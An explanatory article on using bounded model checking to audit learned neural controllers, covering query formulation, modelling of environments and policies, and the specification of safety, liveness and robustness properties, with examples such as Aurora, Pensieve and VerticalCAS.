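# Bounded model checking for auditing learned controllers

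## What bounded model checking asks of a neural policy

Bounded model checking looks for errors in a system by searching all its possible runs, up to a fixed number of steps, for one that breaks a stated requirement. Chip designers adopted the method in the early 2000s. More recently, researchers have applied it to controllers whose decisions come from a neural network, which people don't write line by line and can't check for mistakes by reading. A successful search produces a concrete sequence of situations in which the controller does something its designers ruled out.

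### Policies, environments and traces

A controller works in a loop. At each time step, it receives a description of the current situation, called the *state*, and returns an *action*. The action and outside influences change the situation, and the loop repeats from the new state. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*, usually written π, which here is a neural network. Everything the policy acts on is the *environment*.

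In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020) trained a network to drive a taxi around a ten-by-ten grid and collect passengers. A state consists of the positions of the taxi and three passengers, which makes almost 100 million states. The network chooses up, right, down or left, and the environment moves the taxi one cell in that direction. Whenever the taxi collects a passenger, the environment places that passenger in a random cell.

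A *trace* is a sequence of states and actions that the policy and the environment can produce together. A *property* is a requirement on traces. "The taxi never hits the wall" is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "The taxi eventually picks someone up" is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A trace that breaks a property is called a violating trace, or counterexample.

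### Why a good average says little about rare failures

The taxi network was trained by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. After each action the learner receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the network to maximise the expected total. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard form of this objective as E[Σ γ^t · r_t], where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less.

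That quantity is an average, so it hides rare events. Suppose a normal run earns 100 points, a crash subtracts 1,000, and one run in 100,000 ends in a crash. Crashes then lower the average by a hundredth of a point, too little to see on a training curve. Random testing is only a little better, since 10,000 test runs would have about a 90% chance of missing a failure that rare.

The network controlling the taxi collected 159 passengers per thousand steps on average, and numerous simulations never showed it hitting a wall or circling without a pickup. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues then ran a bounded search and found traces of both failures. A bounded search shows that a failure can happen but not how often, so someone still has to decide how much the failure matters.

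The average can also cover the wrong runs. Eliyahu and colleagues point to learned controllers that decide how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. Developers train them on emulated networks and then expect them to perform on real ones, where traffic and routes change without warning, so an excellent average on the emulator may not carry over to real networks.

A policy's actions also partly determine which states it meets next, so small errors can compound. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give this as a reason that checking single decisions is not enough, since a policy may be robust at each time step taken separately and still reach an unsafe state after many steps. They call checks of one decision "step-wise" and checks of whole trajectories "multi-step", and bounded model checking is of the second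 kind.

### The four ingredients and the query

Before anyone can search, somebody has to write down four things:

- the set of *states* S. If the network takes a handful of numbers as input, each within a range, S can be a box of real numbers, and so infinite;
- the *initial states*, as a condition I(x) that is true when a run may start in x;
- the *transition relation* T(x, x′), which is true when x′ can follow x in one step once the policy has acted;
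- the *bad states*, as a condition B(x) that is true when x breaks the safety property.

The *bound* k is the number of transitions the search covers. The query is then whether there are states x_0, …, x_k such that

I(x_0) holds, T(x_i, x_{i+1}) holds for every i from 0 to k − 1, and B(x_i) holds for some i from 0 to k.

In words: is there a run that starts where runs may start, moves only as the system can move, and is in a bad state at some point within k steps? (Eliyahu and colleagues number their states from x_1 to x_k, so their k counts states, and a bound of 4 in their paper is a bound of 3 in this notation.)

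The network is part of T, because deciding whether x′ can follow x requires computing the action π(x) and then checking whether the environment could respond by moving to x′. T contains no probabilities. In the taxi model, the formula places no constraint on where a collected passenger reappears, so an arrangement of passengers that would come up once in a million pickups counts as much as a common one. The search can therefore find failures that sampling would almost never hit.

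*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) works through an example without a neural network. Two programs share a resource and must never use it at the same time. A state is a pair of bits, each of which is 1 while the corresponding program is using the resource. The only initial state is 00 and the only bad state is 11. In the correct design, the system moves from 00 to 01 or 10 and back again, and never reaches 11. Biere and colleagues then add an erroneous transition from 10 to 11. The query has no solution with k = 0, because 00 is not bad, or with k = 1, because one step leads only to 01 or 10. With k = 2, the sequence 00, 10, 11 satisfies every condition and is the violating trace.

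### A small controller to carry through an audit

Four states are too few to show what a neural policy adds. The next system is still small enough to work out by hand, and it will serve for several later steps of an audit. Its state is a single real number x, which one can picture as the deviation of a machine from its set point. It starts at x_0 = 0 and evolves by

x_{t+1} = x_t + π(x_t) + d_t, with |d_t| ≤ 0.5.

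The term d_t is a disturbance, such as a gust or a bump, about which nothing is certain except its maximum size. The policy is

π(x) = −ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1),

where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is the commonest building block of the networks that verification tools can handle. Nobody trained this policy, but it is a genuine neural network, with one input, a hidden layer of two neurons and one output. As long as x lies between −1 and 1, both neurons give zero and the controller does nothing. At x = 1.2 the first neuron gives 0.2 and the action is −0.2. At x = −1.3 the second gives 0.3 and the action is +0.3. The bad states are those with x ≥ 1.4.

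Here S is the set of real numbers, I(x) is x = 0, T(x, x′) is |x′ − x − π(x)| ≤ 0.5, and B(x) is x ≥ 1.4. For a given k, the query is whether some choice of disturbances d_0, …, d_{k−1} drives x to 1.4 or higher within k steps.

The example also shows that an average can hide large deviations. The policy treats positive and negative deviations alike, so if each disturbance is drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, the average deviation is 0 at every step, whether or not x can ever reach 1.4.

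### Two verdicts of unequal weight

A program called a solver takes the query as a formula and looks for values of x_0, …, x_k that make it true. If such values exist, the verdict is *SAT* (satisfiable), and the solver returns them as a violating trace. Otherwise, the verdict is *UNSAT*. The formula contains a copy of the network for each step, so large bounds take a lot of computation.

After a SAT verdict, anyone can check the trace by feeding its states to the network one at a time and seeing whether the actions and the bad state match those in the trace. One such trace refutes the property, provided that T describes the real system accurately. If T allows moves that the real system cannot make, the trace may be spurious. An UNSAT verdict with bound k shows only that no violating trace has k transitions or fewer, so the first violation may still occur at step k + 1.

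The natural response is to raise k and try again. Given enough time and memory, this procedure eventually finds a violating trace if one exists, but otherwise it never stops by itself. For a finite system, there is always some k large enough to determine whether a violation exists, but Biere and colleagues concede in their 2003 survey that in most realistic cases the method cannot prove the absence of errors.

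Verification of neural policies is limited in principle as well as by the computation it requires. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied ReLU networks acting in environments whose states are vectors of real numbers and whose transitions are piecewise linear, which means they follow a linear rule on each of finitely many regions. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will eventually reach a given condition.

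Their argument shows that the system can act as a general-purpose computer. One state can encode the whole configuration of a Turing machine, with its internal state, the symbol under its head, and the tape on each side of the head stored as a real number. A piecewise-linear update can then carry out one step of the machine. A procedure that could always tell whether the system reaches the "accept" condition would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If the number of steps is bounded, the question becomes decidable, and they give an algorithm that always answers it, though it needs a very large amount of computation in the worst case.

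The theorem is about the whole class of such systems, so it doesn't rule out proofs about particular policies, and some methods can extend a bounded check into such a proof. But the theorem helps explain why people use the bounded query mainly to search for violations.

Bounded model checking would be a poor tool for that purpose if failures typically took thousands of steps to appear, but they often appear much sooner. Akintunde and colleagues use the term "shallow bugs" for malfunctions that occur within a few steps of the start. Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) report in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* that sequences of just two states were often enough to expose a failure in the networking controllers they examined. That figure should be treated with caution, because how soon a failure appears depends heavily on I. If a run may start in any state, it may start right next to a bad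 one, whereas the small controller above always starts at 0, and any failure has to build up from there.

### From circuits to neural controllers

Model checking dates from the early 1980s. The first programs listed a design's reachable states one by one and could handle a few million. In the 1990s engineers switched to binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs that represent whole sets of states at once, and could check designs with 10^20 states or more. But the graphs could grow exponentially and use too much memory.

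In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed fixing a trace length k, writing the query as a Boolean formula, and handing it to a SAT solver. The search tries shorter traces first, so the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible, which makes it easier for a person to understand. In one test, they searched for a deliberate error in a circuit that shares a resource among several users. For 15 users, the better of two BDD-based programs took 1,429 seconds and 702 megabytes to find the error, while both SAT solvers took about a second or less and no more than 3 megabytes. By their 2003 survey, most of the relevant companies had adopted the method alongside BDD-based checking. It tended to perform better than the older method when k was below about 60 to 80 clock cycles.

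A neural controller is much harder to check than a circuit, because it computes with real numbers and its environment usually obeys the laws of mechanics. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues tried bounded model checking on the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole on top of it. The network read the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, then chose the force on the cart. Each step represented 20 milliseconds, and the equations of motion alone required more than 400 constraints per step.

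With this plain translation, the solver checked three steps, or 60 milliseconds of balancing, within the 15-minute limit. The researchers then built special routines for the network and the cart into the solver. With these, it checked a simple property over 500 steps, or ten seconds, but the longest run they report for a more complex property was 10 steps. They acknowledged that only very basic safety properties were within reach.

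Work on policies from reinforcement learning increased in 2019. Kazak and colleagues presented Verily, to their knowledge the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning, and used it on controllers for video streaming, cloud scheduling and Internet congestion. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur ran bounded checks on three standard controllers, including one for an inverted pendulum that must never dip below the horizontal, and found a counterexample for one of the three. Their technique, which split the network's input region into pieces on which the network is linear, handled only two-dimensional regions until *Bounded Model Checking of Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2020) extended it to higher dimensions. Eliyahu and colleagues published Verily's successor, whiRL, in 2021, and Amir, Schapira and Katz presented whiRL 2.0 in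 *Towards Scalable Verification of RL-Driven Systems* (2021).

Scale is still the main problem. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe step-wise checks as the most mature class of tools and say that following a policy over many steps takes a lot of computation. The policies to be checked have also become more varied. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), a language model writes the weights of a policy network directly, without training, and a model checker looks for failures and returns them to the language model as feedback. The checker also attaches a probability to each failure, which the bounded query does not.

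## Modelling the environment and the policy

A solver's verdict holds for the system that its input formulas describe. Whether the verdict also holds for the real controller depends on how the auditor writes the transition relation T and the initial condition I, and on whether the auditor has to modify the network before a solver can handle it.

### Exact, over-approximate and under-approximate models

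Sometimes T can be exact. For the small controller it is one line of arithmetic, and for VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that Akintunde and colleagues checked, it is not much more. Once a second, a neural network picks an advisory such as "do not descend", and the pilot accelerates up or down until the aircraft complies. If h is the other aircraft's altitude relative to the pilot's own, v the pilot's climb rate and a the acceleration, then one second later

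h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

Most physical systems also involve sines, powers or products of variables, which solvers for ReLU networks usually can't handle. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) bounds each such function above and below with piecewise-linear functions. For sin(x² + y − log z), it introduces new variables for the square, the logarithm and the sine of the sum, and bounds each separately. The resulting model is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows every move that the real equations allow, plus some that they don't. Eliyahu and colleagues also over-approximate when an environment is too complicated to describe precisely, by making T permissive enough that it rules out only impossible moves.

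With an over-approximation, an UNSAT verdict also holds for the real system. The model allows every move the real system can make, so if the real system had a violating trace of k steps, that trace would satisfy the model's query and the solver would have returned SAT. A SAT verdict may not hold for the real system, because the trace may use a move that only the model allows. Say an engineer is unsure how large the disturbances to the small controller can be and allows |d_t| ≤ 0.8. For k = 2 the solver can return the trace 0, 0.8, 1.6. But the true limit is 0.5, so x cannot exceed 1 in two steps and the trace is spurious. Someone has to check the trace against the real system to find that out. Tighter bounds produce fewer spurious traces, but they need more linear pieces, and each piece adds a case for the solver to consider.

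An *under-approximation* leaves out some real behaviour, so it can miss real violations. Suppose the engineer looks at logs from a few calm days and writes |d_t| ≤ 0.3. Whenever x is above 1, the policy pulls it back to exactly 1 before the next disturbance arrives, so in this model x never passes 1.3, and the solver returns UNSAT for every k. On the real machine, a disturbance of 0.5 can take x from 1 to 1.5. For an audit, missing this behaviour is worse than producing a spurious trace, which someone can at least check.

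The VerticalCAS model contains an under-approximation of this kind. After "do not descend", the pilot may choose any acceleration a between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Akintunde and colleagues allow only g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, because their framework requires a finite number of next states. Even with only three choices, their faster method generates 3^k separate problems for k steps, or 729 for six. Restricting the values in this way can hide failures, even when both extremes are kept. In the small controller, for example, if d_t can only be −0.5, 0 or 0.5, x is always a multiple of 0.5. The solver still finds x = 1.5, but it would miss any failure that happens only near x = 1.2. The restriction is avoidable in VerticalCAS because h′ and v′ are linear in a, so a solver for linear constraints could treat a as a continuous unknown, just like d_t.

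Some models are neither over- nor under-approximations. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, replace the trigonometric functions in their test environments with piecewise-linear approximations. Unless T also includes the approximation error, both verdicts strictly apply only to the approximated system. Sidrane and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work that used models fitted to data, since finding no violating traces in such a model does not allow a sound claim about the original system.

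The auditor can also leave the simulator as it is and search by running the policy in it. This avoids translation errors, but the search covers only the runs that are executed. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimate how far a simple mathematical model departs from a detailed simulator and add the difference to the simple model as a disturbance, whose maximum size depends on the state and the input. They can then design a controller on the simple model that meets its specification in the simulator with high confidence. The simulator is itself a model, though, and this method does not remove the gap between it and the world.

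### Learned models of the dynamics

When the environment's equations are unknown or too awkward to use, people often train a second network to predict the next state. An auditor can use this network in the transition relation T, provided that T also accounts for the network's errors.

If the true dynamics f are known, the error bound can be a proof. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, introduced this use of neural networks, and Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended it to larger networks and to systems with up to seven dimensions. They prove that the network N satisfies |f(x) − N(x)| ≤ ε at every point of a region. Every real trajectory in that region is then also a trajectory of

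x′ = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε,

so the learned model, with its disturbance, is an over-approximation.

To get the proof, Mathiesen and colleagues divide the region into boxes. In each box, they replace f by a linear approximation plus a bound on its error, and a solver searches for a point where N could be off by more than ε. If it finds one, they compute N's true error there. If that error is within ε, the box was too coarse, so they split it and try again. The method requires f, or at least linear bounds on it, so it can't be used on a system with unknown dynamics.

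Recent work handles unknown dynamics statistically. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, use conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into a margin for its future ones. The simplest version collects 1,000 prediction errors on data not used in training and takes the 901st smallest as the margin. A new error from the same source will then fall within the margin at least 90% of the time. Ma and colleagues calibrate margins for whole trajectories in this way, widen each predicted state by its margin, and check that the widened states avoid all bad states. On cart-pole, their policies kept a high guaranteed probability of safety for 50 steps or more, while none of the five existing training methods they compared gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps.

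How strong is the guarantee? If V of N randomly sampled starting states pass the check, their theorem puts the probability that a whole run is safe at no less than

(V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ),

where α is the error rate allowed for the margins and δ covers the luck of the sample. They used N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With those values the bound comes to about 0.83 even if every start passes, which is compatible with one run in six ending badly. The true failure rate may be far lower, but a bound like this can't replace an UNSAT verdict for anyone worried about failures that occur once in 100,000 runs. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a related point about conformal methods in general: a region can contain the next sample with the promised probability and still be far from the full set of reachable states.

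The margins also depend on where the calibration data came from. Retraining the policy changes which states it visits, and the old margins may not hold in the new states. In the method of *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026), changing the controller affects the prediction error only through the error of the learned model, but the paper leaves bounding that from data to future work.

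Modelling errors are hardest to catch when they involve rare events. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a simulated cart that can hit a wall, and a model of it that is perfect except that it omits the wall. A test on random runs accepts the faulty model whenever none of the runs hits the wall. At the rarest setting, only 0.24% of runs hit it, so even a test of 1,000 runs would accept the model about 9% of the time. A planner using the faulty model drove the cart into the wall in every episode. The study was about planning, but a solver given the same model would return UNSAT for any failure that involves the wall.

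### Where runs may start

Eliyahu and colleagues chose I differently for two of their controllers. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet. They let its runs start from any possible input, because a congestion controller has to cope with any network conditions, including a sudden change of route. Pensieve chooses the resolution of each chunk of a streamed video. Its runs start just after the first chunk has arrived at the default resolution, with the rest of the history at zero.

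Allowing runs to start in any state makes an UNSAT verdict as strong as it can be, but the traces can begin in situations no real run would reach. This would make no sense for the small controller, because a run could start in a bad state. It is workable for Aurora because each bad state combines the network's input with its output, such as heavy packet loss with no cut in the sending rate.

A narrow set of initial states I reduces the computation the search needs, but an UNSAT verdict then covers fewer starting conditions. In the VerticalCAS experiments, the other aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet below the pilot's, 25 seconds before the two lose horizontal separation, and the pilot's aircraft has one of four rates of descent. The model allows relative altitudes from −3,000 to 3,000 feet, so the verdicts apply only to starts within a four-foot part of that range.

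A comparison of two "verified" controllers should start with I, the set of starting states each proof covers. *VESPA* (König, Marton et al., 2026) studies mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, its method produced a policy that provably reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position the environment defines. The paper reports that related proofs covered only 15 to 30% of those positions. The policies were decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks, but the researchers still had to divide the starting positions into 16,384 strips and check each one separately.

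### Disturbances, sensors and other agents

The auditor must also decide what may vary during a run. In the small controller, only the disturbance d_t may vary. In the Lunar Lander game that Hosseini and colleagues used, the disturbance is wind.

Sensor noise affects the policy's input, so the policy acts on a reading x + e rather than on x itself. Suppose disturbances to the small controller stay within 0.3, so with an exact sensor x never passes 1.3 and the machine is safe. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.2, it may read 1.0 when x = 1.2. The policy then does nothing, and the next disturbance can take x to 1.5. If the reading comes from a second network that interprets camera images, nobody can name a hard limit for e. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction here too, to set limits on perception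 error that hold with high probability, while keeping the dynamics exact.

Other agents are harder to model. Akintunde and colleagues assume that the other aircraft keeps to a constant horizontal trajectory, so their audit does not cover an aircraft that turns. An auditor could let the other agents do anything, which is a safe over-approximation, but the search would then mostly return crashes that no policy could prevent, because a driver who is trying to hit another car often can. The auditor therefore needs some assumption about how the other agents behave. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a study of highway driving, notes that surrounding cars with variable speed already make the safety criteria more complex. If the other agents' policies are known, they can all be included in T. Hosseini and colleagues did this for groups of two and four agents,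 and the time to check them grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Controllers that read recent history

Many controllers read a window of recent measurements. Aurora's input has 30 numbers, the last ten values of each of three statistics:

- the latency compared with the lowest latency so far;
- the number of packets sent compared with the number that arrived;
- the rate at which latency is changing.

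At each step, the newest value enters the window and the oldest drops out. If a statistic's window is (h_1, …, h_10) in state x, it must be (h_2, …, h_11) in state x′. Eliyahu and colleagues put this *sliding-window constraint* into T. Without it, the solver could move from a history of ten intervals of perfect traffic to one of ten intervals of heavy loss in a single step, which is impossible because the two histories share nine intervals. The constraint also shrinks the search, since it leaves at most 57 of the 300 numbers in ten consecutive inputs free.

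Aurora's T still leaves the newest entries loosely constrained. It ties them to the sending rate the network has just chosen, but it does not model how a real link responds to that rate. Latency could double and recover from one step to the next in a way that no physical link would allow. The model is therefore still an over-approximation, and some of its traces may be spurious.

Pensieve's T has the same constraint and a few more. The number of chunks left falls by one at each step, and the latest resolution and chunk size must match the network's last choice. The network's input also includes past download times and throughputs. Each determines the other once the chunk size is known, but the relation involves a product, which the solver couldn't handle. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore fixed one of the two quantities in their queries, which cover only runs where that quantity has the chosen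 value. A single model can thus be too permissive in one respect and too narrow in another, in which case each verdict needs a different caveat.

### Changing the policy so that a solver can handle it

The network may also need changes. Aurora's original network used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, but the solver accepted only piecewise-linear functions, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU and retrained the network, obtaining a similar reward. Pensieve and DeepRM, which assigns jobs to a computing cluster, originally output a probability for each action. The researchers trained variants that choose a single action, which for Pensieve is the one with the highest output value.

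The audited policy is then not the deployed one. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their negative results concern variants of the three systems. The similar reward is weak evidence that the two networks behave alike, because networks with the same average reward can fail in different situations. An UNSAT verdict for the ReLU network proves nothing about the original, but a violating trace is still useful, because an auditor can run the original on the same inputs.

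The cleanest solution is to deploy the audited network. If the ReLU version earns the same reward, there is little reason to keep the tanh version. Replacing tanh with ReLU is also less necessary than it was in 2021, since Ma and colleagues point out that current tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle tanh networks directly.

Replacing random choice with the most probable action leaves out real behaviour. Any trace of the definite policy is also a possible trace of the random one, though perhaps an unlikely one. If the top action has a probability of 90% at every step, the random policy follows it for 20 steps only 12% of the time. Eliyahu and colleagues mention that randomness can keep a policy from getting stuck, so the definite version may show loops that the deployed one would soon leave. An UNSAT result also does not cover runs in which the random policy picks its second choice. *Verified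 Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the randomness. It groups similar states, gives each action a lower and an upper bound on its probability within the group, and uses these to bound the probability of failure.

Deployed systems may also have hand-written rules that override the network when its output looks unreasonable. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest including such rules in T. An audit that omits them will report failures that the complete system would have prevented.

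### Policies with memory

A recurrent network carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so the same observation can lead to different actions depending on earlier steps. The query as defined so far assumes that the current state determines the action, so the memory must be made part of the state. Hosseini and colleagues write the policy as a function that takes an observation o and a memory h and returns an action and an updated memory h′. The full state is then the pair (x, h), with I also constraining the initial memory and T requiring each step to start with the memory produced by the previous one. If T left h free at every step, the solver could choose memories that the preceding steps would not have produced.

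The extra variables make the search slower. For a Lunar Lander policy with two recurrent layers of 32 neurons, Hosseini and colleagues needed at most 0.1 seconds to check one step and about 400 to 550 seconds to check the state after ten steps. An older method, which rewrites the recurrent network as a network without memory that grows with each step, reached the 10,000-second time limit at six steps.

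## Stating the failures to search for

A solver can search only for what a formula describes, so a worry such as "the car wastes its momentum" has to become a condition on the numbers in a trace. *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) does this for mountain car. When the car is at the bottom of the valley (position between −0.60 and −0.40) and moving right with a velocity between 0.03 and 0.07, the policy must not accelerate to the left. Any state within those ranges for which the network picks "left" is a bad state.

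*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) treats this pattern, in which a condition on the input implies a condition on the output, as typical of neural controllers. These controllers take sensor readings such as speed, for which engineers can state safe and unsafe ranges. A single pixel has no such range, so anyone auditing a policy that plays a game from its screen must first work out what the picture shows.

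Verification tools cannot always check the requirement people want. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) studies a network that adjusts a drone's flight every half second. The ideal property is that the drone keeps to a safe trajectory forever. Existing tools could not check that, so the researchers replaced it with two simpler tasks, which would not prove the original property even if both succeeded. One left out the system's overall dynamics, and the other covered only a limited time and no longer defined safety relative to a trajectory.

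### Bad states, loops and deadlines

All the searches below look for a possible run, so it helps to have a name for that condition. Let Run_k stand for

I(x_0) ∧ T(x_0, x_1) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k),

where ∧ means "and". Below, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The query for a safety violation is then

Run_k ∧ (B(x_0) ∨ … ∨ B(x_k)).

For a self-driving car, B might hold whenever the distance to the vehicle ahead is zero.

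Liveness is harder, because a finite trace can't normally break a liveness property: the good event might still come at the next step. The exception is a trace that returns to a state it has already visited. Whatever the policy and the environment did between the two visits, they can do again, forever. If G(x) is true of good states, the formula that Eliyahu and colleagues use becomes, in this notation,

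Run_k ∧ ¬G(x_0) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k) ∧ (x_k = x_0 ∨ … ∨ x_k = x_{k−1}).

A robot that circles a pillar and never reaches its target is a violation of this kind. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) checks for infinite loops like this one because the real requirement, that the robot eventually reaches its target, was difficult to formulate for robots without a map. The absence of loops is a weaker property, since a robot can avoid them and still never arrive.

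The formula covers runs that never visit a good state. Often the requirement is instead that the system keep returning to good states, and a run violates this if no state inside its loop is good. Suppose the small controller should always return to within 0.5 of its set point. Disturbances can push x from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. If they then stop, x stays at 1 forever, because the policy does nothing there. The trace 0, 0.5, 1, 1 is therefore a violation, although its first two states are good. For Aurora, the congestion controller, the two requirements are equivalent because its runs may start anywhere, including inside the loop.

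When a controller reads a window of recent history, a loop exists only if the whole window repeats. A two-step loop in Aurora, for example, requires a history that alternates between two sets of measurements throughout the window.

Some systems can never repeat a state. Pensieve, the video streamer, is one, because its count of remaining chunks falls at every step. A car whose state includes a clock or a fuel gauge has the same problem. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore also define *bounded liveness*, which sets a deadline. A violation is a run with no good state from some chosen step l to the end:

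Run_k ∧ ¬G(x_l) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(x_k).

A requirement can say that a good event must happen within k steps. For example, a car waiting at a clear junction might have to set off within 20 steps. Pensieve's policy should at some point choose a resolution above the lowest if every chunk arrives faster than it plays. A violating trace shows only that the event did not happen within k steps, and it might still happen at step k + 1. Here k is both part of the requirement and a limit on the search, and someone has to justify its value.

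Deadlines also catch some failures that the loop search can't find. For example, a robot that covers half the remaining distance to its charging dock at each step keeps getting closer, so it never docks and never repeats a state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop search misses such violations and leave them to future work. Hosseini and colleagues' loop search can likewise refute an "eventually" property but never prove one, and it returns "unknown" if it finds no loop.

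### Where to set the threshold

Terms such as "low latency" also need numerical definitions. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues took low latency to mean that every latency ratio in the window is between 1.00 and 1.01 and every rate of change is between −0.01 and 0.01. They call such choices "fairly ad hoc" and suggest varying the constants to see when the verdict changes.

Yang and colleagues automated this with a tool that repeatedly halves an interval of possible thresholds to find the *breakpoint*, the value at which the verdict flips. One of their tests covered heavy packet loss with low latency, when Aurora should reduce its sending rate. They measured loss by the ratio of packets sent to packets received. The property failed when they allowed ratios from 2 to 100, and held once they raised the lower end of the range to 50.11.

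At a ratio of 2, half the packets are lost, and at a ratio of 50, 98% are. "Aurora slows down under heavy loss" is therefore false if "heavy" means 50% and true if it means 98%. An auditor who chose a ratio of 60 would have reported a proof and missed a serious weakness. The halving method is reliable here because narrowing the input range can only remove violations, so the verdict changes at most once.

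Breakpoints can also reveal differences that don't show up in the reward. Amir and colleagues trained several Aurora networks on the same data until they earned similar rewards, then searched for the loss levels at which each failed to slow down. Some failed only if the highest ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. Others failed once the ratios passed a fixed level, even if the ratios were steady.

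The exact threshold matters less if the verdict stays the same over a wide range of thresholds. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether cart-pole policies keep the pole's angle below limits of 4.5, 6, 9 and 18 degrees while keeping the cart near the centre. A policy with one recurrent layer of 16 neurons failed at all four limits, while a policy with two such layers passed at all four.

The highest value x can reach in the small controller is 1.5, so a limit gives a violation exactly when it is 1.5 or lower. The bad states start at 1.4, and judging whether that is the right place requires knowing what the machine can tolerate. Errors in encoding the property can matter as much as the threshold, and one such error changed a published verdict on Aurora.

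### Comparing two decisions

The properties so far state which actions are right or wrong in a given situation. People often can't specify this for a learned policy, because the point of training was to discover the best action. They may still know how two decisions should relate. *Robustness* means that a small change in the input should not change the action much. *Monotonicity* means that moving an input in one direction should not move the action the wrong way. For example, more packet loss should not raise the sending rate.

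Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, express both in a single form. For every input x in a region X, and every change s whose components stay within chosen limits,

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

where f compares the two actions and d is the tolerance. For robustness, every component of s lies between −ε and ε, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. For the packet-loss example, only the loss reading changes, by between 0 and ε, and f(y, z) = z − y, so the second action may exceed the first by at most d. Earlier work on such controllers mostly fixed x at one chosen point and checked small changes around it. Here x can be anywhere in X.

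The tool diffRL gives a solver two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with input x + s. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, the network scores each action and the policy takes the one with the highest score. Queries are hard to solve when they leave open which score is highest, so diffRL lists every pair of actions (a, b) that would break the property and generates a separate query for each. The solver then checks whether there is an x and an allowed s such that a has the highest score at x and b has the highest score at x + s. The property fails exactly when at least one of these queries has a solution.

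Pensieve has six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A drop of three or more levels counted as a violation of monotonicity, which gives six forbidden pairs of bitrates. Robustness also rules out rises of the same size, so it forbids twelve.

### What the comparisons found

Zangooei and colleagues applied diffRL to Pensieve, Aurora and CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. They checked robustness and two monotonicity properties for each system.

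| Controller | Action | Monotonicity properties | Change that counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | one of 6 bitrates | higher throughput or a fuller buffer should not lower the bitrate | 3 levels or more |
| CMARS | one of 15 or 30 allocation levels | more demand from other groups should not raise a group's share; a weaker signal should not lower it | 8 levels or more out of 15, or 16 or more out of 30 |
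| Aurora | any change in sending rate | more acknowledged packets or lower latency should not turn an increase into a decrease | average output falls from at least 0.25 to at most −0.25 |

Aurora needs no pairs, because its network outputs a single number, the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5 from which the controller draws its action. If one mean is at least 0.25 and the other is at most −0.25, the chance of drawing an increase from the first and a decrease from the second is at least 0.69², or about 48%.

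All three controllers had violations. The largest reported jump was in CMARS with 30 levels. In a nearly idle network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29. In a 15-level version, a small input change in a moderately busy network cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. Measurement noise alone could cause changes that small in the inputs.

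The tolerances are generous, so a "safe" verdict is weaker than it may sound. Pensieve could respond to a slight rise in throughput by dropping from 4,300 to 1,850 kilobits per second and still pass, because the drop is only two levels.

The researchers also checked Pensieve at several points during training. Early versions of the larger of two networks broke the throughput property more often than later ones, but a few violations persisted to the end. Some pairs that a solver had ruled out at one checkpoint also became possible after more training. A proof about an intermediate version may therefore not hold for the final one, which needs its own check.

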